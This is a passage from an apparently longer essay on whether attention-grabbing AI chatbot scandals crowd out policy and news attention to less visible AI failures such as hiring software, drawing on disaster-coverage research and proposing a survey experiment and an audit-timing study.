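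"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" found that disasters were less likely to appear in the news, and less likely to receive American relief, when they coincided with other big stories. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster on the busiest news days needed about six times as many as one on the quietest. The effect was concentrated among moderately newsworthy disasters, because the very largest made the news regardless.

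They also estimated that a food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 people to have the same chance of television coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. Unlike an eruption, a famine may have no specific date or picture until it is far advanced. This finding is the closest in this section to the contrast between a shocking transcript and a slow failure, and it concerns coverage of real deaths.

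This finding may not fully carry over to AI, because a chatbot scandal is closely related to other AI failures, whereas the Olympics have nothing to do with earthquakes. An editor who runs a story about Sydney may assign a reporter to AI permanently, and that reporter may later investigate hiring software. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its old logs, where it found the Medicare breach. News about one AI failure could therefore either crowd out news about another or lead to more of it, and we can't tell from Eisensee and Strömberg's result which is more common.

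Decisions about relief are also unusually quick. An official has to decide within days whether to send tents, whereas a law on automated decisions takes years, during which several scandals may pass. Legislators can return the next year to a law that drops off the agenda, but tents that arrive a year late are of little use.

### How concern can rise while action falls

Institutions can shift their attention away from less visible AI failures even when individuals remain as concerned about them as before. In a hypothetical example, a legislative committee has time for one hearing on AI, and its members follow the public's ratings of concern on a ten-point scale.

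| | Before a chatbot scandal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about loan software | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Concern about chatbots | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Subject of the hearing | Loan software | Chatbots |

Nobody in this example became less worried about loan software, and concern about it even rose slightly, as it might in an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. But loan software no longer got a hearing. A survey would correctly find no distraction in individual worry and would miss the lost hearing.

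A real committee may have room for several hearings, enough to cover both subjects. Whether one subject displaces the other depends on how firmly an institution's capacity is fixed. Texas's legislature meets for 140 days every other year, so a bill that isn't taken up in one session may wait two years. A television bulletin has a nearly fixed length. A news website can add pages but not reporters, at least until the next budget. Research funders can create a new programme for AI safety, but its reviewers may come from the small group who already judge proposals on algorithmic fairness. Capacity tends to be fixed in the short run and more flexible over several years, so diversion is most plausible in the weeks after a scandal.

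Action on a popular cause can also replace action on an unpopular one, and chatbot laws might have had this effect in Colorado. Voters who think of AI as a single problem may stop pressing for rules on loan software once a chatbot law passes, even though they tell pollsters that such software worries them. A poll that measures only concern can't detect this. Pollsters would have to ask, before and after the law passed, whether the government had already done enough.

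### The case that the distraction charge fails

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument against existential risk as a list of premises. Critics claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If so, the argument goes, such talk distracts people from the harm AI causes today.

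For each effect attributed to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than fear of extinction does. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is "largely unsupported".

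They don't rule out some distraction. For example, a developer worried about present harms might spend its effort removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential disaster. If it has only one data team, one problem has to wait, however much the team's managers care about both.

Much of the evidence in this argument shows that concern about present harms continued or grew. Internet searches related to AI ethics held steady or rose, and organisations that work on it kept their funding. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction wiped out other concerns, but it doesn't show how much those concerns would have grown without such talk, so partial diversion remains possible. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation gives him an interest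 in the conclusion but doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, though it accepts that distraction sometimes happens. Given Hoes and Gilardi's results and the research on COVID-19, that is a sensible starting assumption, at least about what individuals worry about. Eisensee and Strömberg's evidence suggests it is a poor one for newsrooms and relief agencies.

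Swoboda and colleagues wrote about extinction, but their questions are just as useful for chatbots. The record of laws suggests that chatbot scandals influenced lawmakers, but it does not show whether other AI laws would have gone further without those scandals.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here makes people choose between a chatbot transcript and a less visible failure. The equal-harm comparison proposed earlier, between a printed conversation and an agent's logged error, would show which one people prioritise. To measure diversion, researchers would also need a group that reads only about the less visible failure. A modified version of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could include such a group.

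Everyone in the new experiment would read the same short report of an audit, which found that a hiring tool had wrongly rejected 200 qualified applicants. What they read before it would differ:

1. One group reads a disturbing chatbot conversation, quoted in full, along with the fact that 200 users suffered harm in similar conversations.
2. A second group reads a plain summary of the same chatbot case, with no quotations.
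3. A third group reads an equally gripping story that has nothing to do with AI, such as a fire on a ferry.
4. The last group reads only the audit.

The participants would then rate their concern about each kind of AI failure and divide 100 days of inspectors' time between chatbots, hiring software, agents and feeds. Finally, they could ask for more inspectors, at a stated cost to taxpayers. This last choice matters because a transcript might make people want to spend more on inspecting AI overall, in which case attention to chatbots would not reduce inspection of the other failures.

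| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The transcript group gives hiring software fewer days than the audit-only group, even after any extra inspectors | Diversion |
| The transcript group asks for more inspectors, and hiring software keeps its days | Chatbot stories add attention without diverting it |
| The transcript diverts days but the plain summary doesn't | Quotable text causes the diversion |
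| The transcript and the summary have the same effect | The harm itself matters, or any chatbot story does |
| The ferry story reduces the extra inspection people ask for | Any gripping story competes with AI |

The experiment would have to be large. If the number of days people give to hiring software has a standard deviation of 25, the rule of thumb used for the feed experiments requires 16 × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,500 people per group to detect a shift of two days. Four groups would need 10,000 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. Researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, since a shift that lasts only a few days is unlikely to affect legislation.

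Even a clear result would describe members of the public, who don't assign reporters or schedule hearings. The researchers could run the same experiment with editors and legislative staff, but few would have time. Those who took part might also be more even-handed than they are at work, because they would know they were in a study.

A better test of institutions would copy Eisensee and Strömberg's method. Government auditors and courts publish findings about automated systems throughout the year, often on dates they chose long in advance. Researchers could compare findings published during a chatbot scandal with findings of similar importance from quieter weeks, and count the news stories, parliamentary questions and new investigations that followed each. The scandal's timing would be unrelated to how serious the findings were, unless officials had held back an embarrassing report until the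 press was busy.

This comparison is difficult because it requires many audits. Suppose 50% of findings get national coverage in a quiet week and 30% during a scandal. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.2² = 96 findings in each group, where 0.24 is the variance. Eisensee and Strömberg had thousands of disasters. Few governments publish nearly that many investigations of automated decisions, and those that do would have to continue for years before anyone could run the comparison.
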